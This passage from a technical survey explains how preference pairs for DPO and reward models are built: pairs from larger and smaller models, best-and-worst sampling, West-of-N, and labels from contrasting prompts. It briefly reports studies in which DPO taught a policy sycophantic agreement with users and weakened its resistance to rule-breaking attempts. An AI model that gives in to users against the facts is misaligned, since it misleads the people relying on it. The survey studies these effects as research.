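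The recipe still worked with different labels, a different training algorithm, and a different policy. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels, and training on its labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Training with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, gave 62.4. When the policy was OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the Qwen pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, and that model's own, more expensive preference data raised it to 54.8.

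### How far apart the two models should be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which allows 21 pairings. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing, using 100,000 prompts and always marking the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from every model on a scale of 1 to 5, and they defined the gap between two models as the difference between their average scores. The trained policy improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, which helps explain the tie.

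In this experiment, no gap was too large. This doesn't necessarily contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that pairing the best response with the worst doesn't give the best policy, because 0.55 is an average over a whole dataset. Some pairs have a much larger gap, and others have the wrong label because the smaller model sometimes answers better. Widening the average gap increases the typical difference and also removes wrong labels, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It therefore gives a minimum distance between two models but doesn't identify the ideal gap for a single pair.

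Training made the policy worse when the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell in these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own. Pairing the 72B model with still smaller models did not make the policy worse, so very good chosen responses do no harm if the rejected ones are poor enough.

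The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, though less than the gap. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote them, the policy improved less than the gap alone would predict, probably because that model was so much weaker than the policy. Once the model writing them was about as good as the policy, using a stronger one added little. Imitation, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model still beat imitation of the 72B model's responses. That comparison may favor DPO, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained to imitate responses from people and GPT-4o and may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

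### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model is a vector in $d$ dimensions, and it classifies a point by which side of the plane perpendicular to that vector the point lies on. One vector classifies every point correctly, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

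The student, with cosine $\alpha_0$, learns from two teachers with cosines $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. For each random point, training pushes the student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. The two pushes cancel when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, it moves in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's, with both arrows scaled to the same length. The component of this movement along the correct arrow is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are, and the rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors.

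Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. The left side is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is the part of the teachers' errors that would make the student's existing mistakes worse. Teacher errors that point elsewhere do little damage at first, but they build up, so training also has to stop in time.

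Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, the useful signal is about 0.10, and $e$ must stay below about 0.12. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so $e$ is usually tiny. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs at these accuracies would improve the student.

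The word "randomly" is the weak point, because language models learn from much the same text and probably share many mistakes. If a policy already writes too much, for example, and the larger teacher writes more than the smaller one, the difference between the teachers is in the same direction as the policy's error. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, under which a pair keeps its full weight however well the policy has learned it. Finally, the proof implies that gains keep growing with the gap, but the measured gains levelled off.

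None of these experiments trained a reward model. A policy can improve even if the training signal is only roughly right, but a reward model has to rank new responses correctly. It could score well on these pairs by recognising which model wrote each response. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Kim and colleagues ranked responses largely by model size and had to filter the resulting pairs to get a useful reward model.

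### Released models that use such pairs

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason at length first. For the reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. For direct answers, the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data. They trained on both sets with a variant of DPO and saw improvements in maths, coding, chat and other areas, but didn't test the Qwen3 pairs separately. Hugging Face doesn't mention delta learning, and Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, say the project "converged" on a similar setup.

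The Allen Institute for AI explicitly adopted this idea for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its reasoning model had already imitated so many good examples that training it further to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning made it worse. The developers therefore paired the same Qwen3-32B responses with much poorer ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

| Benchmark | 7B model, before and after DPO | 32B model, before and after DPO |
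|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |

This is a harder setting than the original experiments because the policy was already strong. The gains in maths and programming are well beyond the noise the developers measured. Instruction following got worse at both model sizes, but later reinforcement learning more than made up for it. Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO than directly after imitation.

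For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers combined 125,000 pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B with another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 picked from the responses of 23 models. Geng and Lambert say they deliberately put weak models into that pool and used the worst response as the rejected one, so the judged pairs also contrast strong responses with weak ones. They also list problems that the original study did not cover, including a length bias and policies that identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

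Reusing the Olmo 3 pairs doesn't guarantee a gain. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. DPO on the pairs at first made this model less accurate, although the same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary model. To speed up learning, the developers had tuned the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning, so the pairs probably didn't cause the earlier drop.

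### Replications and failures in 2026

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports a successful replication on reasoning tasks. One set of pairs had a 7B model's responses as chosen and a 3B model's as rejected. The other paired correct responses with incorrect ones from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. DPO on either set improved the policy by a similar amount, even though imitating the 7B model's responses made it worse.

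The results in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) are less consistent. Pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use search, did not improve a stronger policy. The study also checked responses from seven other model pairings against known answers. The larger model was right more often in all seven, but in most individual pairs both responses were wrong, so the known answer couldn't show which was better.

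Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to this method in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took an existing preference dataset, with responses from many models and labels from a judge, and regenerated the responses to its prompts with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. They trained six policies of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The original data raised the benchmark average of all six policies, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The two-model data raised the average of three policies by at most 1.6 points and lowered that of the other three, one of them by 3.0 points. Other pairings from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families did little better.

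Curci and colleagues blame habits that distinguish the two generators but have nothing to do with quality. If the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker model in 30%, a policy could get 75% of the labels right by picking the response with bullet points and guessing when both or neither have them. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With many generators, the model that uses bullet points most often sometimes writes the rejected response, which weakens the shortcut.

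Their measurements fit this account. Policies ordered the two-model training pairs about 27% more accurately than the judged pairs but did worse on benchmarks. On school maths problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one pairing and fairly well for another. Using nine generators instead of two, still without a judge, raised the average gain for three of four policies, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B. The judged data gave that policy a gain of 3.8 points, so variety explains only part of the difference. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, which would have tested the cause directly.

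It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues got such different results. Curci and colleagues didn't replicate that work exactly, since they never tried Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, or Tülu-3-8B-SFT as the policy. Length may matter too. The larger model's response was longer in 82% of Curci and colleagues' main pairs, while in Geng and colleagues' best dataset the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average, perhaps because the 1.5B model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. But the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and also did poorly. For now, a developer who has a good judge and many generators has little reason to stop using them, and one who has neither should try several pairings.

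A policy can also learn unwanted traits that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one on factual questions when the user objects. The rate in Olmo 3 7B rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Qwen3-32B switches 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on the pairs from these two models gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels gave 0.6%.

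As with the bold headings, the policy learned the direction of a difference between the two models, but this difference can't be seen in any single pair. Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user, and removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. Earlier safety tests by Geng and colleagues had hinted at the problem. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to talk into breaking its rules than the 1.5B model, and training on pairs from these two models lowered the policy's score for resisting such attempts from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts are probably part of the cause.

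Filtering individual pairs doesn't remove the trait, so checking the two generators is more promising. Blank and colleagues found that, across 15 pairings, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. A developer can measure that ratio before generating any pairs.

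## Sampling many outputs from one model and choosing two

When the two responses in every pair come from different models, the policy can learn to tell the models apart instead of learning what makes a response good. Sampling both responses from one model avoids this, because both reflect the same model's habits. If that model is the policy, the responses are also on-policy. But the way the responses were produced doesn't show which is better, so a scoring model has to rank them.

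The usual method, the best-and-worst rule, pairs the highest-scoring of $n$ responses to a prompt with the lowest-scoring. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that five samples per prompt are enough for large gains. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses four, scored by the open model gpt-oss-120b. When several responses tie for best or worst, the developers pick one at random. For safety prompts, they keep a pair only if the best response scores above 3 out of 5, the worst scores at least a point lower, and neither is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *BEACON* (2025) takes 16 samples per prompt and drops the prompt if all 16 get the same score.

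The scores determine both which responses enter the pair and which one is marked as better. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses widens the gap between their scores, which makes the label more reliable. It also makes the pair more likely to include a response that the scoring model badly misjudged, because a large error can produce an extreme score.

### West-of-N

Pace and colleagues used the best-and-worst rule to train reward models, and called the method West-of-N, from "worst" and "best". In their main experiments it works as follows:

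1. Train a base scorer on half of a dataset of human comparisons. It reads two responses together and gives the probability that the first is better.
2. Sample 64 responses to each remaining prompt from the policy that the reward model will later help to train.
3. Find the best and worst in a knockout tournament. The scorer compares random pairs, then winners meet winners and losers meet losers until one of each remains. This takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 2,016.
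4. Optionally, filter the pairs. One filter drops those whose order the scorer is least confident about, and another drops those that the policy was least likely to write.
5. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled and new pairs. This one scores a single response at a time, as reinforcement learning requires.

The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. In the last column, the reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, and an independent preference model compares that summary with a single ordinary one.

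| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus two samples per prompt, labelled by the scorer | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best and a random other sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best and worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues report an accuracy gain of up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data in an earlier study of the same task. The 2.3% is probably relative, because accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.5%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points or 2.3% of the starting value. In their own tests, West-of-N helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, and sometimes more. They suggest this is because the human-labelled responses often came from other models and so gave the reward model little information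 about this policy's outputs.

Labelling pairs of ordinary samples made the reward model slightly worse. Most such pairs are close in quality, and the scorer often mislabels them. As the number of samples rose, GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels, and eventually agreed with them more often than with human labels the annotators were confident about. Both filters improved the results further.

Pairing the best response with a random one lowered the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons but raised the win rate. When Pace and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on samples from the updated policy, the accuracy gain shrank, but the reward model picked better responses. Accuracy on other models' responses is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a reward model will judge the policy's own.

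### The theorem and its premise

Pace and colleagues also prove that West-of-N labels are usually right when the number of samples is large. Write $\hat P(a \succ b)$ for the scorer's probability that response $a$ is better than $b$, and $P^*(a \succ b)$ for the true probability. The theorem assumes that the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of responses to every prompt. With enough samples, the selected pair has the highest $\hat P$ of any pair the policy could write, so for any other pair $a, b$

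$$P^*(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) \ge \hat P(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat P(a \succ b) - \varepsilon \ge P^*(a \succ b) - 2\varepsilon$$

If the true preference is certain for at least one pair, the selected pair's label has at least a $1 - 2\varepsilon$ chance of being correct. This minimum is 80% when the error bound $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and zero when it is 0.5.

Because the condition must hold for every pair, $\varepsilon$ depends on the scorer's largest error rather than its average error. Suppose a scorer is nearly perfect but gives top marks to any response that ends by praising itself. If the policy writes such a response once in ten thousand samples, the average error is tiny, but $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. A large enough sample will include such a response, and the selection step will mark it as chosen. The base scorers agreed with 67% to 73% of human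 labels, depending on the task, but average agreement does not limit the largest error.

The assumption that some preference is certain is easier to satisfy. A policy sampled without limit will eventually write nonsense, and almost any sensible response is certainly better. Such a pair is easy to label correctly, but a model learns very little from it.

Under a more forgiving model of the errors, the method can work without the theorem. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. A scorer that orders 72.5% of random pairs correctly would then order the best and worst of 5 outputs correctly about 90% of the time, and the best and worst of 64 more than 99% of the time. These rough figures depend on errors staying modest at the extremes, which would have to be tested empirically.

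At 64 samples, Pace and colleagues saw no sign that selection was exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested selection from up to 8,192 samples. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, trained much smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and used each small model to select the response it scored highest. The largest true gain from this selection grew only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons. Past a certain point, choosing from more samples raises the small model's score for the selected response but not the response's true quality, which can fall. The number of samples worth drawing therefore depends on how well trained the scorer is. However, the experiment tested only selection of the best response,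 and West-of-N also needs the worst response to be truly bad.

### Seven positions on the reward distribution

The best-and-worst rule gives wider score gaps as the number of samples grows, but Xiao and colleagues found that wider gaps don't keep improving a policy trained with DPO. They tested four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning, and the released instruction-tuned versions of both. They scored responses with ArmoRM, a public reward model, and evaluated the trained policies by their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a win rate of 23.8%, the rule worked best with 20 samples.

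The gaps in this table are the expected distances between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations of the scores for a prompt. They are not from the study.

| Samples per prompt | Expected gap between best and worst | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
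| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

To separate the effect of the gap from the effect of sample size, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They then took seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to $\mu + 2\sigma$, $\mu + \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu - \sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$. These gave 21 possible pairings, and in each the higher-scoring response served as the chosen response. They trained one policy for each pairing with each of the four models, 84 in total.

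Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ did best in most cases. It brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of 5 responses. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ reached 34.63%, although both responses were well above average. Even this was better than no training, and none of the 84 policies ended up worse than it started.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the low training loss on best-and-worst pairs to overfitting. When they instead paired the highest-scoring response with the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the loss barely fell, which they attribute to the two responses being too close for the policy to distinguish.

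Their mathematical argument for overfitting has a weak step. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and conclude that a wide score gap leaves almost nothing to learn. But DPO uses the policy's implicit reward, so a wide score gap doesn't weaken the training signal until the policy has learned the pair. The conclusion may still hold, since a policy probably learns obvious pairs very quickly.

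### Is the gap too wide, or is the worst response the problem?

A second experiment, with 400 samples per prompt and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, helps to answer this.

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest-scoring response chosen | Win rate, response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
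| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 400 lie on average about 3 standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the highest-scoring response with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ therefore gives a gap of about $5\sigma$, and so does pairing one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the lowest. Training on the first kind of pair gave a win rate of 49.1%, and training on the second gave 39.4%. Pairs with the same score gap can produce very different policies, and using the lowest-scoring response seems to cause the lower win rate.

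Using the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ instead of the lowest-scoring one raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%, even though only four or five of 200 normally distributed scores lie below $\mu - 2\sigma$. Xiao and colleagues also tried $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$, which did about as badly as the lowest-scoring response. These are hardly separate tests, because most sets of 200 would contain nothing below $\mu - 3\sigma$ and the closest response would usually be the lowest-scoring one.

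It isn't clear why the lowest-scoring responses score so low. Some may be broken, for example by endless repetition, in which case training on them teaches the policy to avoid faults it almost never has. Others may be good responses that the reward model scored too low. Reading a few dozen would probably show why.

A wide range of rejected responses worked, though not the lowest-scoring one. With the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, win rates differed by less than a point for rejected responses between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and the mean, which is too small a difference for a test on 805 questions to detect reliably. The data support a gap of roughly 3 to 5 standard deviations between the two responses better than any exact position for the rejected one.

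This also explains why the rule that Xiao and colleagues recommend works. They pair the best of $n$ responses with the worst of 5 random ones, which they describe as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. By exact calculation, the worst of 5 normal draws averages about $-1.2$ standard deviations and falls below $-2$ only about 11% of the time. Reaching $-2$ on average would take about 27 draws. The best of 200 averages about $+2.7$, so the rule gives a gap of about 3.9, almost the same as the gap of 4 in the most successful pairing. Compared with that pairing, its chosen response is better and its rejected response is much less extreme.

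Under this rule, win rates generally rose as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200 for all four models, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell slightly after 100. With a different reward model, Skywork, the win rate rose and then levelled off. Scores on four academic benchmarks barely changed over the same range, so the extra sampling mainly improved chat answers.

The gain also looks smaller next to earlier results. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% for DPO with the best and worst of 5 responses, but the SimPO paper had reported 48.2% for the same method and Llama model. Compared with 48.2%, the 49.1% from pairing the highest-scoring of 400 responses with the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is an improvement of 0.9 points for 80 times as many samples. SimPO itself had reached 53.7% with 5 samples, so changing the training algorithm helped more than changing the pairs.

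*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to want a very good chosen response. DPO has no direct signal to make an excellent response more probable if the pairs contain nothing like it. The experiments with bold headings and weak teachers show that a policy can still go further than the chosen responses in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones. But a developer who is already sampling from the policy can get a better chosen response by sampling more.

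### Training a reward model on extremes

A reward model has to rank mediocre responses as well as excellent and terrible ones, but pairs of the best and worst samples contain few mediocre responses. The best of 5 sampled responses falls below the 75th percentile for about 24% of prompts, while the best of 64 does so for about one prompt in 100 million.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Their formulas are simplest when the best and worst come from two separate sets of $N$ responses. Let $F$ be the share of the model's responses that are worse than a given one. That response is the best of its set with a probability proportional to $F^{N-1}$, and the worst with a probability proportional to $(1-F)^{N-1}$. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training gives each response the logarithm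 of the ratio between how often it is chosen and how often it is rejected. When each individual response is rare, this comes to

$$r = (N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$$

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The score rises steadily with $F$, so the reward model ranks every response correctly, including the mediocre ones it seldom saw. Larger $N$ also stretches the scores apart. The response at the 75th percentile scores 1.1 above the median one when $N = 2$ and 4.4 above it when $N = 5$, which correspond to preference probabilities of 75% and 99%.

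In practice, both responses come from the same set, so the formula is only approximate, though it becomes more accurate as $N$ grows. The limited size of real datasets is a bigger problem. Wide margins make the order easier to learn from a few pairs, but they leave few comparisons in the middle, so the scores there are less certain. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, and a small $N$ with more prompts when labels are easy to obtain.

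They tested this with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using another reward model's scores as ground truth. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but required generating twice as many responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 points, but with real text the smaller $N$ only caught up with the larger one.

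These results seem to conflict with those of Pace and colleagues, who found that $N = 2$ made the reward model worse. The labels probably explain the difference. Pukdee and colleagues used the same model to label the pairs and to define the true preferences, so no label was wrong. In West-of-N, an imperfect scorer labelled the pairs, and pairing the extremes helped partly because the scorer labelled those pairs correctly. West-of-N also kept the human comparisons in the training mix, which may have supplied the pairs of intermediate difficulty that its own pairs lacked.

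The range of quality among the sampled responses also affects accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues found that sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy on a safety test, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it. Extra high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on school maths, because the sampled answers were already good and the test mostly required telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones. On general prompts, accuracy was higher when the sampled responses were spread across the middle and upper range of quality than when they were clustered within it.

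### Other selection rules and tasks

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, found no harm in choosing pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' scores. Their policy answers questions about images. For each question, language models write a checklist of specific criteria, and a judge scores 32 sampled responses against it. The chosen response must meet almost all the essential criteria, the rejected one must clearly fail some, and their scores must differ by at least 5 points. Among pairs that passed these checks, choosing those with the largest gap gave a benchmark average of 61.0, compared with 60.8 for choosing at random and 60.0 for choosing the smallest gap.

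This fits the study of reward distributions more closely than it seems to. The best and worst of 32 normal draws lie about 2.1 standard deviations either side of the mean, almost exactly where Xiao and colleagues got their best results. The match is only approximate because checklist scores aren't really normal. Still, a developer with about 30 samples may not need to avoid the lowest-scoring response, whereas one with 200 does.

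The checks on each response had more effect than the choice of gap. Without the rules about essential criteria, the average fell to 58.4. In a separate test on three visual question-answering tasks, selecting pairs only by whether the final answer was correct lowered the policy's average from 81.1 to 75.8, while the checklists raised it to 82.7.

*Ada-RS* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a random one. It accepts a pair with probability

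$$e^{(\Delta - \Delta_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the pair's score gap, $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest gap, and $\beta$ here a constant that sets how strict the selection is. The widest pair always passes, and one that is narrower by $\beta$ passes 37% of the time. The training set therefore leans towards easy pairs but keeps some closer ones.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, take their responses from 30 models instead of one. Scoring all 30 responses to find the best and worst takes a lot of computation, so they predict each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, then send the judge only two responses that are likely to be far apart in quality. Their data matches or beats earlier datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. They also report that pairs labelled by model size alone, with Qwen 3 32B preferred over Qwen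 3 0.6B, were useful only for DPO. This supports the earlier suspicion that such pairs are poor training data for a reward model.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares selected pairs with random ones in DPO that draws new samples throughout training. The selection method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, and a judge labelled them. Random pairs gave similar win rates, and selection made each round of labelling and training about 20 times slower. Selection did help in one case, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The result doesn't count against the best-and-worst rule, because implicit reward is the policy's own estimate and may not predict well which response a judge will prefer. Some selection methods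 also consider how different the two texts are, as well as their scores.

### Human input in the scoring model

How much human labelling these methods avoid depends on how the scoring model was trained. The main version of West-of-N labels new pairs with a scoring model trained on human comparisons. Xiao and colleagues use public reward models that were most likely trained on human comparisons too.

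Pace and colleagues also trained base scorers on comparisons labelled by a language model and on pairs from contrasting prompts. West-of-N improved on all of them, though the gains were smaller when the base scorer was less accurate. For the Reddit summaries, starting from AI labels worked about as well as starting from human ones. The version that started from AI labels used no human comparisons, but its policy had learned from summaries written by people, so it belongs in the category of methods that use human demonstrations.

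The *LLM-jp-4* recipe relies even less on human input, since it prompts a released model to give the scores and needs no comparisons of its own. Yu and colleagues also prompt a released model, but they base some of their checklists on trusted human answers, which are close to demonstrations.

Using less human input is risky if it means using a weaker scorer. When Oh and colleagues used a small, older reward model as the judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With stronger judges, win rates were lower and accuracy fell less.

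## When a pair can be labelled without inspecting it

A developer who has no scoring model worth trusting can still label pairs by construction, provided that three conditions hold:

- The guidance raises quality on average.
- The rise is large compared with the spread of quality among outputs from the same source. Otherwise luck often puts the random output ahead.
- The guidance changes the quality the developer wants to teach and little else.

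The rise needed depends partly on how good the alternative is. Labels that are right 70% of the time are poor if an expert could label the pairs instead, but excellent if the only alternative is a coin toss.

### Two overlapping distributions

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to compare labelling by contrasting prompts with labelling by a judge. The model represents the quality of a response as a single number. For outputs from one prompt, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and guidance raises the mean by $m$. Yang and colleagues simulated 100 million pairs, but the model can also be solved exactly. The formulas and table below are not in their paper, but they match its simulated results.

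The guided output's quality minus the random output's is normally distributed, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The label is right whenever this difference is positive, which has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. At $m = 3$ this is 98%.

For a pair whose true gap is $d$, either the guided output is better by $d$ or the random one is. The first case is $e^{md}$ times as likely as the second, so the label is right with probability

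$$\sigma(md) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-md}}$$

At $m = 3$, this averages 0.574 over pairs with a gap of at most 0.2, the same figure Yang and colleagues got by simulation.

| Rise in mean quality, $m$ | Labels that are right | Pairs with a gap below 0.5 | Labels that are right at a gap of exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| 1 | 76% | 22% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 11% | 73% |
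| 3 | 98% | 3% | 82% |

Stronger guidance makes the labels more accurate, even on close pairs, but it also leaves fewer close pairs. At $m = 3$, the labels are nearly perfect, but almost all the pairs are easy.

The formula $\sigma(md)$ is the Bradley-Terry model with a score of $m$ times the true quality. The normal distributions therefore justify using the Bradley-Terry loss even without annotators. With enough pairs, a reward model would learn to rank responses correctly despite the wrong labels, because at each quality gap the labels are wrong exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

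### Compared with a judge

The judge in the model estimates the quality of each response with a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. It is right on 75% of pairs of unguided outputs, but on only 52.8% of those with a gap of at most 0.2, because its errors are much larger than the differences in quality.

For a gap of $d$, the judge is right with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. When $d$ is small, this is about $\tfrac12 + 0.28d$, while the constructed label is right with probability of about $\tfrac12 + 0.25md$. On the closest pairs, the constructed label is therefore more accurate once

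$$m > \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13$$

A judge has almost no basis for choosing between two nearly equal responses, but knowing which one had help is still slightly informative. Over all guided pairs, close or not, the constructed label becomes more accurate than this judge at a similar point, when $m$ is about 1.2.

The threshold on the closest pairs rises as the judge improves. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the threshold is $1.13/s$, so if the errors are halved to $s = 0.5$, guidance must raise quality by 2.3 standard deviations to match the judge. Most pairs would then be easy, and a developer with such a judge would probably do better to use it.

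Yang and colleagues expect larger models to write less varied responses and to judge them more accurately. The same prompts would then push the two responses further apart, relative to that variation, than accurate labels require. They therefore suggest a weaker contrast between the prompts for larger models, though they used the same prompts for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B in their experiments.

### What the measured accuracies imply

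To check their labels, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and counted how often it agreed with each method.

| Task and generating model | Judge labels on ordinary pairs | Constructed labels on contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% |

The constructed labels did better in every row, but the two methods labelled different pairs. Contrasting prompts produce pairs with wider gaps, which are easier for any labeller to judge.

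Setting $\Phi(m/\sqrt{2})$ equal to each of these accuracies and solving for $m$ gives an estimate of how much the guidance achieved. For helpfulness, 68% corresponds to an $m$ of about 0.66 and 74% to about 0.91. Both are far below the value of 3 in the appendix's example, and below its threshold of 1.13. However, the real judges were also worse than the one in the example, which lowers the threshold. An accuracy of 56% on ordinary pairs corresponds to errors about five times the spread of quality and a threshold of about 0.2. For the 30B judge, the errors are about 1.8 times the spread and the threshold is about 0.6. By this calculation, the constructed labels had a comfortable advantage at 7B and a narrow one at 30B.

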